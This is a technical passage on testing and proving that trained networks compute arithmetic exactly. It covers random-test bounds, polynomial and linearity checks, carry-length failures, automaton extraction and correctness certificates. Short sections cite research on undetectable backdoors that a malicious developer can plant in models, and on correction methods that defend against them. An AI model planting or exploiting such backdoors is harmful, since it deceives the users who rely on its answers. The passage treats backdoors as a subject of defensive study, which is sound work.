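Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract grammars from transformers trained on balanced brackets. They compare each candidate grammar with the transformer on random examples, using Angluin's formula to set the number of examples. Their program also records any unbalanced string that the transformer accepts. One such string proves that no grammar of the intended kind describes the transformer. But da Silva and Yovine stress that finding none is weaker evidence and gives no PAC guarantee, because the strings come from the learner's own search instead of a fixed distribution. For the same reason, a long record of correct answers in ordinary use does not by itself justify the 3/N limit.

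### Very low failure rates

By the 3/N rule, showing that failures are very rare takes many tests. To establish a failure rate below one in a billion for random 5,000-digit sums, we would have to test about three billion pairs, which would take almost five years at a billion steps per second.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about aircraft and nuclear reactor control systems, whose required failure probability is typically between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure.

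They also considered two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the faults already found. In an earlier experiment, other researchers had tested a program and repaired it after each failure. Its failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If this trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met the aircraft standard at ten inputs per second. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

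The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 programs and a million inputs, programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same examples could also share faults.

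Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the required level in 16 days. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) concludes that the levels one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

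### Functions that cannot differ rarely

Passing random tests is weak evidence that a controller is correct, because a small controller can have a very rare fault. For example, we can add 30 states to the binary adder so that it stops early whenever the left-hand number begins with one particular sequence of 30 digits. This 41-state controller fails on about one in a billion random pairs of long numbers.

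For some kinds of functions, this can't happen. A nonzero polynomial of degree *d* in one variable has at most *d* roots. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* therefore agree at no more than *d* points, the roots of their difference. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. If we choose the value of each variable at random from a set of *s* numbers, two different polynomials of total degree at most *d* agree with probability at most *d*/*s*. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published a version in 1978 as a method for testing programs.

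Modulo the prime 101, (x + y)³ and x³ + y³ differ by 3xy(x + y), which is zero only if x = 0, y = 0 or x + y = 0. They therefore agree on 301 of the 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs, or 2.95%, just under the lemma's limit of 3/101, or 2.97%. The probability that any two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at all of ten random points modulo 101 is less than one in 10¹⁵. By comparison, ten passes for a controller could not rule out a failure rate as high as 26%.

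The lemma doesn't help with the digits of a sum. When we add two binary numbers of *n* digits, the final carry is a polynomial of degree *n* + 1 in those digits, because it can depend on all the carries before it. Each digit has only two possible values, so the lemma's bound is (*n* + 1)/2, which is useless because it is always at least 1.

The lemma also requires us to know that both functions are polynomials of low degree. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to test the simplest case of this assumption. Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, presents the test for functions that take a string of *n* binary digits and return 0 or 1. Such a function is linear if it adds up a fixed selection of the digits modulo 2. The test chooses two random strings *x* and *y*, and checks whether

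f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

with all additions modulo 2 and without carrying. Suppose *f* adds the first and third digits of a three-digit string. For x = 101 and y = 011, we have x + y = 110. The three values of *f* are 0, 1 and 1, so the equation holds.

The test uses only three values of *f*. Two would not be enough for any test, because any values at two different nonzero strings fit some linear function. If *f* differs from every linear function on at least a share ε of all strings, each run of the test fails with probability at least ε. After 3,000 passes, we can conclude with 95% confidence that some linear function agrees with *f* on at least 99.9% of strings.

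We then check whether it is the right linear function. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a wrong one would pass 20 random comparisons with the reference only about once in a million attempts. In total, we need the correct answers for 20 strings, whereas ordinary random tests would need them for about 3,000 to reach the same limit of 0.1%.

### Correcting and checking single answers

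If a program for a linear function f is right on most inputs, we can use it to get the right answer on any input. To find f(x), we choose a random string *r*, run the program on x + r and on *r*, and add the two outputs. If both outputs are right, their sum is f(x + r) + f(r), which equals f(x) because the contributions of *r* cancel. Each of the two strings is uniformly random on its own, so if the program fails on 0.1% of strings, both outputs are right at least 99.8% of the time, even if the program always fails on *x* itself. By repeating the calculation with new random strings and taking the most common answer, we can make an error as unlikely as we want.

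Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld combined a test and a correction method of this kind for several numerical functions. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that once a program has passed the test, we can correct its answers with whatever confidence we choose.

Ordinary addition can also be corrected in this way if we drop the final carry, which means calculating modulo some number *n*. To add *x* and *y*, we choose a random *u* and use

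(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

This replaces one addition with two additions and a subtraction, all of which the faulty program can do. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that returns wrong answers for a randomly chosen 15% of inputs. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, and if we repeat the calculation 1,001 times, the majority answer is almost certain to be right.

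This correction largely makes up for the weakness of random tests on numbers of a fixed length. A few thousand passes can show that a network is right on most pairs, and the correction then gives reliable answers for every pair of that length. But the network still makes the same mistakes when used alone, and its traces are no more likely to match the reference's. The correction also doesn't work for the 89-state controller on 30,029-digit numbers, because the controller is wrong on every such pair.

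Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checkers, which check a program's answers one at a time. A checker takes the program and an input, and may also run the program on other inputs. It must almost always accept the answer if the program is correct on all inputs, and almost always reject the answer if it is wrong, even if the program is correct on every other input.

Multiplication has a simple random check. Suppose a network outputs *c*, a number of at most 2,000 digits, as the product of two 1,000-digit numbers *a* and *b*. We choose a random ten-digit prime, divide *a*, *b* and *c* by it and keep the remainders. If *c* is right, multiplying the first two remainders and dividing the result by the prime leaves the third remainder. A wrong *c* passes only if the prime divides ab − c, which has at most 2,000 digits and so can be divisible by at most 222 ten-digit primes. There are about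 404 million ten-digit primes, so the chance that a wrong answer passes is less than 1 in 1.8 million.

### Applying these methods to trained networks

To use the Schwartz-Zippel lemma directly, we would need to know that the network computes a polynomial of low degree. The scores of a DFST are polynomials if we represent each reading as a list of zeros with a single 1. But the degree rises by one with each reading, so it reaches 50 million in a 5,000-digit addition. The network then selects the highest score, and this selection is not a polynomial.

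Correction requires the reference function to have a suitable structure, such as linearity, but the network only has to be right on most inputs. The remainder check for multiplication makes no assumption about the network, but we have to repeat it for every answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues use correction to protect machine-learning models against backdoors, which a malicious developer can plant to make a model give chosen wrong answers on certain inputs. Some backdoors are impossible to detect without breaking standard encryption. Their method therefore evaluates the model at random points related to the input and combines the results, without trying to find the backdoor. This works only if the true answers are close to a function with a known structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The combined answers only have to be accurate on average and nearly the same as a clean model's,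 which is a more modest aim than exact learning.

Other researchers have automated the search for equations that make correction possible. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, found such equations for 43 of 80 mathematical functions using linear regression, and for 64 with the help of language models. One is for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which many neural networks use:

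σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r))

Their program found this equation from 15 random samples, and they believe it is the first of its kind for the sigmoid function. A programmer could use it to correct a faulty implementation, but the sigmoid is only one component of a network.

Polynomial checks can also help verify that a company ran the model it promised. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that turns the steps of a transformer's calculation into claims about polynomials, which a verifier checks at random points. If the output did not come from the registered model, at least one of these claims is false. The protocol can show that the company ran the registered transformer faithfully, but it does not test whether that transformer has learned the right algorithm.

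Property testing, the field that grew out of the linearity test, usually treats a function as a black box. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) instead studies tests that examine parts of the network itself, and notes that this approach has received little attention. Papazov and colleagues compared their arithmetic networks' traces directly with those of the reference algorithm, and used proofs to establish exactness.

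## Faults that random tests miss

Adding numbers with uniformly random digits almost never requires a carry to travel far, so a network that can only handle short carries may pass random tests on very long numbers. A tester who knows how addition works can expose the fault with a single sum that needs a long carry.

### How far a carry travels

When we add two binary numbers, each column does one of three things:

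- It generates a carry if both digits are 1, which has probability 1/4.
- It passes on any carry that arrives from the right if exactly one digit is 1, which has probability 1/2.
- It absorbs any carry that arrives if both digits are 0, which has probability 1/4.

In 0111 + 0001 = 1000, the rightmost column generates a carry, the next two pass it on and the leftmost absorbs it. In *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants*, Izsak and Pippenger (2008) call the columns that generate and pass on a carry a carry-propagation chain. The chain in this sum is three columns long.

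The probability that a chain of at least *k* places starts in a given column is 1/4 · (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹ = 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. In a sum of two *n*-digit numbers, such a chain can start in n − k + 1 columns, so the expected number of these chains is

(n − k + 1) / 2ᵏ⁺¹

For 5,000 digits and chains of 40 places, this is 4,961/2⁴¹, or about 2.3 in a billion. On average, we would have to add about 440 million random pairs to see one carry pass through the 39 places after the column that generated it. With the schoolbook adder, this would take more than eight months at a billion steps per second. But if we choose the numbers ourselves, we can produce such a carry with a single addition, by adding 1 to a row of forty 1s.

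When two random *n*-digit numbers are added, the longest carry chain covers log₂ *n* − 0.67 places on average, which is 11.6 places for 5,000 digits. The standard deviation is just under two places, however long the numbers are. Doubling the length of the numbers adds only one place to the average, although it makes the adder's trace about four times as long.

Computer designers have studied this average since 1946 because the longest carry determines how long some adding circuits take. Pippenger (2002), in *Analysis of Carry Propagation in Addition*, derived it by elementary methods. *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*, by Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues, gives a short argument based on data compression. Wherever a column passes on a carry, the two numbers have opposite digits, so we can reconstruct that part of the first number from the second number and the chain's position. For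 5,000-digit numbers, we need 13 binary digits to state the position of a 40-place chain, but we can leave out the 40 digits it covers. This shortens the description of the first number by 27 digits, which is possible for fewer than one in 60 million strings.

Suppose a network adds correctly unless a carry covers more than K places. The table shows the network's chance of passing a random test with ten pairs of 5,000-digit numbers. Ten is the number of pairs Papazov and colleagues used in 2026.

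| Longest carry handled correctly (K) | Chance of passing all ten pairs |
|---|---|
| 10 places | 0.0005% |
| 12 places | 5% |
| 15 places | 68% |
| 20 places | 99% |
| 30 places | 99.999% |

The grid adder carries slightly differently, because it completes each carry before it fetches the next digit of the right-hand number. A carry therefore runs through consecutive 1s in the left-hand number as it stands on the grid at that point. The probability that a carry from a given column covers at least *k* places is still 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, since the digit in that column, the digit being added to it, and the next *k* − 1 digits to the left must all be 1.

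Long carries are even rarer in decimal addition, because a column passes on a carry only if its two digits add up to nine, which has probability 1/10. Multiplication does not necessarily make carries longer. Izsak and Pippenger proved that when a circuit of a standard design multiplies a long random number by a fixed odd constant of at least 3, the longest carry in the final addition has almost the same distribution as in an ordinary random sum.

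### The Neural GPU

This weakness of random tests showed up in an earlier network that seemed to have learned arithmetic. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, which writes the whole input into an array of cells and then repeatedly updates all the cells at once. Each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its neighbors. The number of updates grows with the length of the input, so information can travel from one end to the other.

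They trained it on about 200,000 random examples of adding or multiplying binary numbers of up to 20 bits. For each task, they trained 729 networks with different settings and reported the best one. It made no errors on sums or products of 2,000-bit numbers, the longest that their implementation could comfortably handle. Usually only a few of the 729 networks did this well.

The test numbers for addition were 100 times as long as the training numbers, but their carries were mostly short enough to occur in training. In a random sum of two 2,000-bit numbers, the longest carry covers about ten places on average, which fits easily into a 20-bit training example. Only about one such sum in 2,100 has a carry of more than 20 places. A network that failed only on these sums would still get more than 99.9% of random sums right.

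Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that networks trained on binary addition got more than 99% of random sums right, even when the sums were much longer than those in training, but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places. Adding long carries to the training data helped only a little. The training numbers had 20 digits, and the resulting networks usually handled carries of 20 places but not 30.

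They also trained 1,121 networks for decimal addition that differed only in their random seed, and measured the carry length at which each began to get more than half of its answers wrong. For 94% of the networks, this was between seven and nine digits. Almost all the others reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. They estimated by rough extrapolation that finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts. A random sum of two 100-digit decimal numbers has a carry of eight or more places only about four times in a million, so ordinary test scores would barely distinguish the best network from a typical one.

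Price and colleagues found other faults in networks for decimal multiplication that made errors on fewer than 1% of random pairs of 100-digit numbers. These networks failed much more often on pairs whose product is 10¹⁰⁰ or 10¹⁰⁰ − 1. They also made mistakes on single-digit numbers with many leading zeros. One network multiplied 2 by 2 correctly, but when both numbers had 99 leading zeros, its answer contained a block of stray digits. It failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single-digit numbers padded this way. Networks with different seeds failed on different pairs. Averaging several networks could therefore remove these errors, but not the failures on long carries, which all the networks shared.

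### Repeated digits

Papazov and colleagues responded to these failures by adding a structured test. At each length, the network has to reproduce the reference's trace both on the random pairs and on every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit. There are four such pairs in binary and 100 in decimal. The researchers reported in 2025 that these pairs were the hardest inputs they had found in extensive testing. Their best networks passed both tests, but the structured test resembled the training examples more closely than the random one did, because the training data included short repeated-digit numbers.

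In 2026, Papazov and colleagues no longer deliberately added repeated-digit numbers to the training data. For each task, they trained nine DFSTs, one for each combination of three training lengths and three schedules for the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. All nine binary addition networks, which learned from 25 traces each, passed the random test at 5,000 digits, but only five also passed the repeated-digit test. At the maximum length, five of nine networks passed both tests for decimal addition, three for binary multiplication and two for decimal multiplication.

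The two tests can also give different results during training. The table shows results for a DFST and a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, as they learned binary addition. It gives the greatest length at which each model passed each test, up to the maximum of 5,000 digits.

| Network | Training updates | Random pairs | Random and repeated-digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFST | 200,000 | 5,000 | 2,630 |
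| DFST | 300,000 | 1,258 | 1,062 |
| DFST | 400,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| GRU | 500,000 | 5,000 | 526 |
| GRU | 900,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the researchers had stopped training the GRU as soon as it passed the random test at 5,000 digits, they would have kept a network that failed on much shorter numbers.

Long carries are one possible reason for these failures. On the grid, adding two rows of 1s in binary starts with a carry through the entire left-hand number. The other three binary pairs involve no carries. In decimal, only nine of the 100 pairs have a carry this long, those with a row of 9s on the left and any digit except 0 on the right.

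The DFST's update rule suggests another reason. When the controller walks along a row of thousands of 1s, it multiplies its state vector by the same matrix, A[1], at each step. Suppose each 1 makes an unwanted part of the vector grow by 0.2% relative to the rest, while each 0 shrinks it by 0.3%. On random digits, the unwanted part slowly fades. On 5,000 consecutive 1s, it grows by a factor of about 22,000 and can change which action gets the highest score.

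Papazov and colleagues also tested a variant of the DFST whose state vector consists of probabilities that add up to 1, so an error of this kind cannot grow without limit. For this variant, every recorded result was the same with and without the repeated-digit pairs. This fits the second explanation but does not establish it, because the variant also differed in its training and in how it was run during testing.

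A controller can pass both tests and still have a simple fault. For example, we can change the binary adder so that it counts the places a carry has covered, up to 30. If a carry of 30 or more places ends at a 0, the changed controller leaves the 0 there instead of writing 1. This takes about 30 additional states. The controller passes the repeated-digit test at every length, because the only long carry in that test ends at the blank to the left of the number. A random pair of 5,000-digit numbers exposes the fault about twice in a million attempts. But the controller fails whenever we add 1 to a number made up of a 0 followed by 30 or more 1s.

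### Counterexamples from automaton learning

The repeated-digit test requires someone to guess which inputs will be difficult. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead used the network's internal states to guide the search. They trained recurrent networks to accept or reject strings according to a simple rule, such as whether the brackets are balanced. They then applied Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns a finite automaton from the classifications of individual strings and counterexamples to the automata it proposes.

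The network itself supplies the classifications. To find counterexamples, Weiss and colleagues build a second, rougher automaton by grouping the network's state vectors:

1. Start with all state vectors in one group. Each group serves as one state of the rough automaton.
2. Explore the rough automaton and L*'s proposal side by side until they disagree about a string.
3. Run the network on that string. If its answer contradicts L*'s proposal, the string is a counterexample, and L* revises its automaton.
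4. Otherwise, the rough automaton has put state vectors that behave differently into the same group. Split the group and return to step 2.

Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the proposed automaton differ. We can tell whether the network made a mistake on that string by comparing its answer with the intended rule.

One network learned to recognize simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. In 1.6 seconds, the guided search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, and it soon found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net" as well. When Weiss and colleagues replaced the guided search with random strings of increasing length, they found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one they had supplied at the start. The addresses can contain 38 different characters, so only about one in two million random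 strings ends in ".net".

Random search also did poorly on balanced brackets mixed with letters. For one network, it found two counterexamples in 400 seconds, and the resulting automaton handled brackets nested up to two deep. The guided search found ten, each in less than 11 seconds, and reached a depth of eight. The network had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings, but it accepted one of the ten, an unbalanced string.

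Another experiment came close to comparing a network with its reference directly. The network was trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It scored 100% on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the exact automaton for the intended rule. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

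The procedure did not find such faults in every network with a perfect score. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated rules, it produced an automaton identical to the intended one. This does not prove the network correct, because the comparison with the rough automaton may have missed a difference. For networks with complicated behavior, the search can become very slow and produce automata with tens of thousands of states, though it usually finds several errors first.

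A similar search could compare a controller with a reference agent, provided it discarded readings that the reference never produces.

### Combining random and structured tests

A failed structured test proves that the model is wrong and often suggests why, but passing shows only that the model is correct on that input. Random tests let us put a bound on the failure rate and can reveal faults that nobody suspected.

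We can combine the two by choosing the difficult feature at random. For carries, we would choose a length uniformly from 1 to 5,000 places, then construct a pair of 5,000-digit numbers with a carry of that length. If a network fails on every carry of more than K places, it passes ten such tests with probability at most (K/5,000)¹⁰. Ten passes would rule out any limit below about 3,700 places with 95% confidence. Ten passes on pairs with uniformly random digits would rule out only limits up to about 12 places.

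This approach requires the tester to know which features matter. The 89-state controller would pass all these tests, because its fault has nothing to do with carries. No choice of tests works in every case. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can differ from the original on inputs that no efficient method can find by querying the two.

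## Proving that a particular learned model is exact

Confidence in a trained network can come from proof as well as from random tests. Before the 2025 argument, Cai, Shin and Song proved in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) that several networks they had trained to add and sort were correct on every valid input.

### Recursion leaves finitely many cases

They used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), which Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas introduced in 2015. In NPI, a recurrent network runs a set of small named programs. At each step, the network takes a few cells of a scratch pad as input and either calls another program, changes the scratch pad or returns to the calling program. For decimal addition, the scratch pad has four rows, for the two numbers, the carries and the result. A program called ADD1 adds the digits in one column, and LSHIFT moves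 one column to the left.

In the original version, the main program, ADD, calls ADD1 and LSHIFT in a loop. The network's state carries over from one column to the next, so its behavior at column 5,000 could depend on all the columns before it. Cai and colleagues changed the training examples so that ADD deals with one column and then calls itself. An NPI resets the network's state to zero at the start of every call, so the new call has no record of earlier columns.

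Each call to ADD therefore reads only two neighboring columns, the one it adds and the one LSHIFT moves to. There are 10,000 ways to fill two columns with digits, or 20,000 if we include the incoming carry, plus some cases at the ends of the numbers. A network that starts from the same state and reads the same cells always takes the same actions, so one test of each case is enough. If every test passes, the network adds numbers of any length correctly.

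The proof depends on a complete list of cases. Cai and colleagues started with every observation ADD could receive at the beginning of a valid problem, followed the reference algorithm, and added every observation each program could receive next until nothing new appeared. The list must include every case the network could encounter, or some would go unchecked, and it should exclude situations that never arise, because the reference may have no defined action for them. They then chose problems that together cover every case on the list. The trained networks reproduced the reference's trace on all of these problems, for addition, quicksort, a variant of bubble sort, and topological sort, which orders the points of a graph so that every arrow points forward.

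For addition, both the looping and the recursive version passed every test, up to 5,000 digits, so the test results would not have shown which network had a proof. But for bubble sort, after training on arrays of at most two numbers, the looping version sorted 6.7% of random arrays of three numbers and none of the arrays of eight, while the fully recursive version sorted every array tested, up to 90 numbers.

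This method needs more supervision than a DFST receives. The training traces include each program's name, its arguments, and the points where it starts and returns, so they show how the reference algorithm is organized, including its recursion. A grid agent's trace has no such labels. Cai and colleagues also note that the list of cases could be far too long, or even infinite, if the inputs were images of handwritten digits or recordings of speech.

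### Reading a table off a trained network

A DFST never resets its state vector, so its runs do not split into short independent pieces. Papazov and colleagues therefore first extract a small explicit controller from the network, then prove that this controller is exact. Neither of their two extraction methods uses the reference algorithm's internal states.

The first method, metric extraction, groups similar state vectors:

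1. Run the network on a sample of valid inputs and let it choose its own actions. At every step, record the state vector before and after, the symbol read and the action.
2. Connect any two vectors that are closer than a chosen distance. Vectors linked directly or through a chain of others form a group, and each group becomes a state of the new controller.
3. If vectors in the same group lead to different actions on the same symbol, halve the distance and return to step 2.
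4. If one group and one symbol lead to several groups, merge those groups and check for conflicts again.
5. Once there are no conflicts, merge any states that have the same entries and lead to equivalent states.

The resulting table has entries only for combinations of state and symbol that occurred in the sample. For binary addition, 100 sums of numbers with at most ten digits gave 23 states, which step 5 reduced to 22. Decimal multiplication needed 2,000 products and gave 182 states. The researchers had chosen 1,645 of these products to cover the situations that arise in the reference algorithm, so this extraction relied on knowing the algorithm.

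The second method works for the Softmax DFST, the variant whose state vector consists of probabilities. Each column of its matrices also consists of probabilities, for the next state, the symbol to write or the move. After normal training, Papazov and colleagues train the network for another 5,000 updates with a penalty for every column:

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ⋯)

The penalty is 0.5 for the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for 1 and 0. Its weight in the training objective rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, which pushes each column towards a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. By the end of training, the largest probability in every column of the arithmetic networks was within 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of 1. The extracted controller takes the most probable option in each column. The extracted controllers had 17 states for binary addition and 52 for binary multiplication. The method could not be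 used for decimal arithmetic because Softmax DFSTs could not learn even small decimal training sets.

### One phase at a time

The search through pairs of states can reject a correct extracted controller because it also tries readings that never occur on the grid. To avoid this, we need to know which readings are possible at each point of a run.

Papazov and colleagues divide the reference's runs into phases. A phase consists of a state of the reference and some information about the agent's surroundings, such as "carrying a 1, with two blank cells already behind it". Each phase comes with a list of the symbols the agent may read there, the phase that follows each symbol, and a set of states in which the extracted controller may be. Their phase-simulation lemma says that the two controllers have the same trace on every valid input if these conditions hold:

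- Both controllers start in the first phase.
- Every valid run of the reference follows the phases and reads only the listed symbols.
- For each listed symbol and each permitted state, both tables write the same symbol and make the same move, and both next states belong to the same next phase.
- Both controllers stop when they reach a final phase, and not before.

The proof is by induction, much like the earlier argument that controllers with the same whole policy have the same trace. As long as the two agents have acted alike, they read the same symbol. By the second condition, this symbol is on the list. By the third, they again take the same action, and their next states belong to a common phase. The two agents therefore act alike at every step, even if the run never ends.

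For binary addition, the second condition depends on a pattern in the grid between rounds. After the adder has processed *k* digits of the right-hand number, the top row holds the sum of the left-hand number and the value of those *k* digits, followed by the plus sign and the remaining digits. The marker below has moved *k* columns to the left. For 101+11, the top row changes to 110+1, then to 1000+, and finally to 1000. Papazov and colleagues prove that each round preserves this pattern for numbers of any length, including numbers with leading zeros.

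They derive 27 phases from this pattern. The table shows how the 11-state adder and the 22-state extracted controller add a 1 to the digit above the marker. An arrow points from a controller's current state to its next state.

| Situation | Symbol read | Action in both tables | Adder | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a 1 above the marker | 0 | write 1, move down | 5 → 7 | 10 → 11 |
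| Add a 1 above the marker | 1 | write 0, move left | 5 → 6 | 10 → 18 |
| Carry | 1 | write 0, move left | 6 → 6 | 18 → 18 |
| Carry | 0 | write 1, move down | 6 → 7 | 18 → 19 |
| Carry | blank | write 1, move down | 6 → 7 | 18 → 20 |
| First cell below, after a carry | blank | leave blank, move right | 7 → 7 | 19 → 20 |
| First cell below, after a carry | blank | leave blank, move right | 7 → 7 | 20 → 20 |

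State 10 of the extracted controller has no entry for a blank, but it never needs one, because the adder writes a 0 into the cell above the marker before each round if that cell is blank. The cell might otherwise be blank when the right-hand number is longer than the left-hand one.

After a carry, the extracted controller can be in state 19 or state 20, depending on whether the carry ended at a 0 or at a blank. Only state 20 has an entry for the marker. The missing entry in state 19 makes no difference, because a carry always ends to the left of the marker, so the first cell below is blank and the controller moves to state 20 from either state.

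These rows are seven of the 50 comparisons in the proof. None of the 50 involves the length of the numbers. The proof covers numbers of any length because it also shows that the phases cover every valid run.

A controller with a fault cannot satisfy the lemma, even if only very long inputs expose the fault. The faulty 14-state controller, for example, can be in any of its four counting states while it scans the left-hand number. All four must therefore belong to that phase, but the last one stops when it reads a digit, whereas the adder moves on. The check can reject correct controllers, though, because the phases may also allow sequences of readings that never occur. Someone then has to divide the phases more finely.

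### Eight certificates

Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs of this kind, which they call certificates.

| Task | Extraction | States | Phases | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | Grouping | 22 | 27 | 50 |
| Binary addition | Sharpening | 17 | 27 | 52 |
| Binary multiplication | Grouping | 61 | 67 | 130 |
| Binary multiplication | Sharpening | 52 | 94 | 201 |
| Decimal addition | Grouping | 52 | 59 | 266 |
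| Decimal multiplication | Grouping | 182 | 207 | 1,509 |
| Universal simulator | Grouping | 44 | 92 | 160 |
| Universal simulator | Sharpening | 28 | 91 | 162 |

A computer can make 1,509 table comparisons almost instantly. The hard part is finding the right phases and proving that they cover every run. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, generated the proofs, and the three researchers verified them. The researchers also published programs that check the finite conditions on the tables. These programs don't cover the inductive arguments about inputs of every length, which are written as ordinary mathematics.

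The universal simulator runs any Turing machine described on the grid, and can place three bookmarks and jump to them to save time. Its training traces came from only five machines, with inputs of at most five symbols. The certificates cover every correctly encoded machine that uses blanks, zeros and ones, with every nonempty input, including machines that never halt. No program can decide trace agreement with a reference of this kind for every learned controller, but 162 comparisons and an induction prove agreement for this 28-state controller.

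### From the table back to the network

The certificates prove that the extracted controllers are exact. They cover the trained networks only if each network always acts like its extracted controller. For each extraction method, Papazov and colleagues give a condition under which this holds.

For metric extraction, the condition is graph stability, which means that the extraction succeeds and gives the same table however many further runs of the network we add to the sample. If this holds and we add any run of the network to the sample, the new table must contain every step of that run. The new table is the same as the old one, so the old table already described the run correctly.

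This condition comes close to assuming what we want to prove, and the evidence for it is limited. For binary addition, the table last changed at the fourth of 100 inputs. If we treat the remaining 96 as independent random tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such sums would change the table. This bound applies only to numbers of at most ten digits. For decimal multiplication, the table last changed at input 1,870 of 2,000, and the remaining 130 inputs didn't change it.

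For the Softmax DFST, the condition concerns leakage, meaning how far the state vector is from the extracted controller's current state. If that state is the first of three, the ideal vector is (1, 0, 0). For an actual vector of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the leakage is 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06. The condition is

ε + 2ρ < μ

Here ε is an upper limit on the leakage at every step of every valid run, and ρ is an upper limit on the rounding error in any score. The decision margin μ is the smallest lead the right action has over any other when there is no leakage.

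Each score is a weighted sum of the entries in the state vector, with weights between 0 and 1. The right action's lead over a rival is the difference between two such sums, so its weights lie between −1 and 1, and leakage can reduce it by at most ε. Rounding can lower the right action's score by up to ρ and raise the rival's by up to ρ, reducing the lead by up to another 2ρ. If ε + 2ρ is less than the margin μ, the lead stays positive and the network takes the right action. For example, with a margin of 0.9, leakage of 0.06 and rounding errors of at most 0.001, the lead is at least 0.838.

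After sharpening, μ is almost 1, so the network could tolerate a lot of leakage, but ε has to hold for runs of every length. Papazov and colleagues support the condition by measuring how sharp the final probabilities are, and they state that the measurement does not prove it. They ran their reported length tests for Softmax DFSTs before the sharpening.

Their measurements are enough for a partial guarantee, although they do not derive it themselves. In exact arithmetic, each matrix column adds up to 1, so an update cannot increase existing leakage. It can add new leakage of at most twice the probability missing from the largest entry in a column, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The total therefore stays below the margin for about four million steps. The schoolbook adder takes fewer steps than that for any two numbers of up to 1,400 digits, so in exact arithmetic the sharpened network for binary addition is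 correct on all of them. The argument does not cover 5,000-digit numbers, which take about 50 million steps.

The leakage may never get that large in practice. If a wrong state and the right one both lead to the same next state, the leaked probability returns to the correct state. A proof that this happens often enough would establish the condition for every length. Another way to establish it is to set the small probabilities to exactly zero, which prevents leakage as long as the arithmetic keeps zeros and ones exact, but the resulting network is just the extracted table written as matrices.

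### What remains to be tested

After extracting a table from the network, we still have to determine whether the network agrees with that table on every input. There are infinitely many inputs, so finite tests cannot settle this, just as they could not settle whether the network agrees with the reference.

The second question is narrower, however, because the certificate can expose faults in the learned rule that no sampled run has triggered. Suppose a network had learned the rule of the 89-state controller, which first fails on right-hand numbers of 30,029 digits. Metric extraction from sums of at most ten digits would never record a wrong action. But the third walk in this rule counts cells modulo 5, and no third walk in the sample ends with a remainder of zero, so the table would have no entry for reading the marker at that count. The certificate requires this entry because the phases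 allow a walk of any length, and the proof would fail without it. The sharpening method reads the table from the weights, so its table would contain the wrong action.

This works only if the extraction distinguishes the counting states. If their vectors are so close together that the extraction puts them in one group, it could produce a correct table from a faulty network. Otherwise, the main remaining question is whether small deviations in the state vector ever grow large enough to change an action. Long runs are much better evidence about this than about rare faults in the rule, because the deviations can grow at every additional step.

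Anyone who only needs a correct adder can use the extracted controller and discard the network, without proving that the network is exact. Papazov and colleagues similarly describe their method as a differentiable search followed by a discrete readout.

### Proofs that cover the trained network

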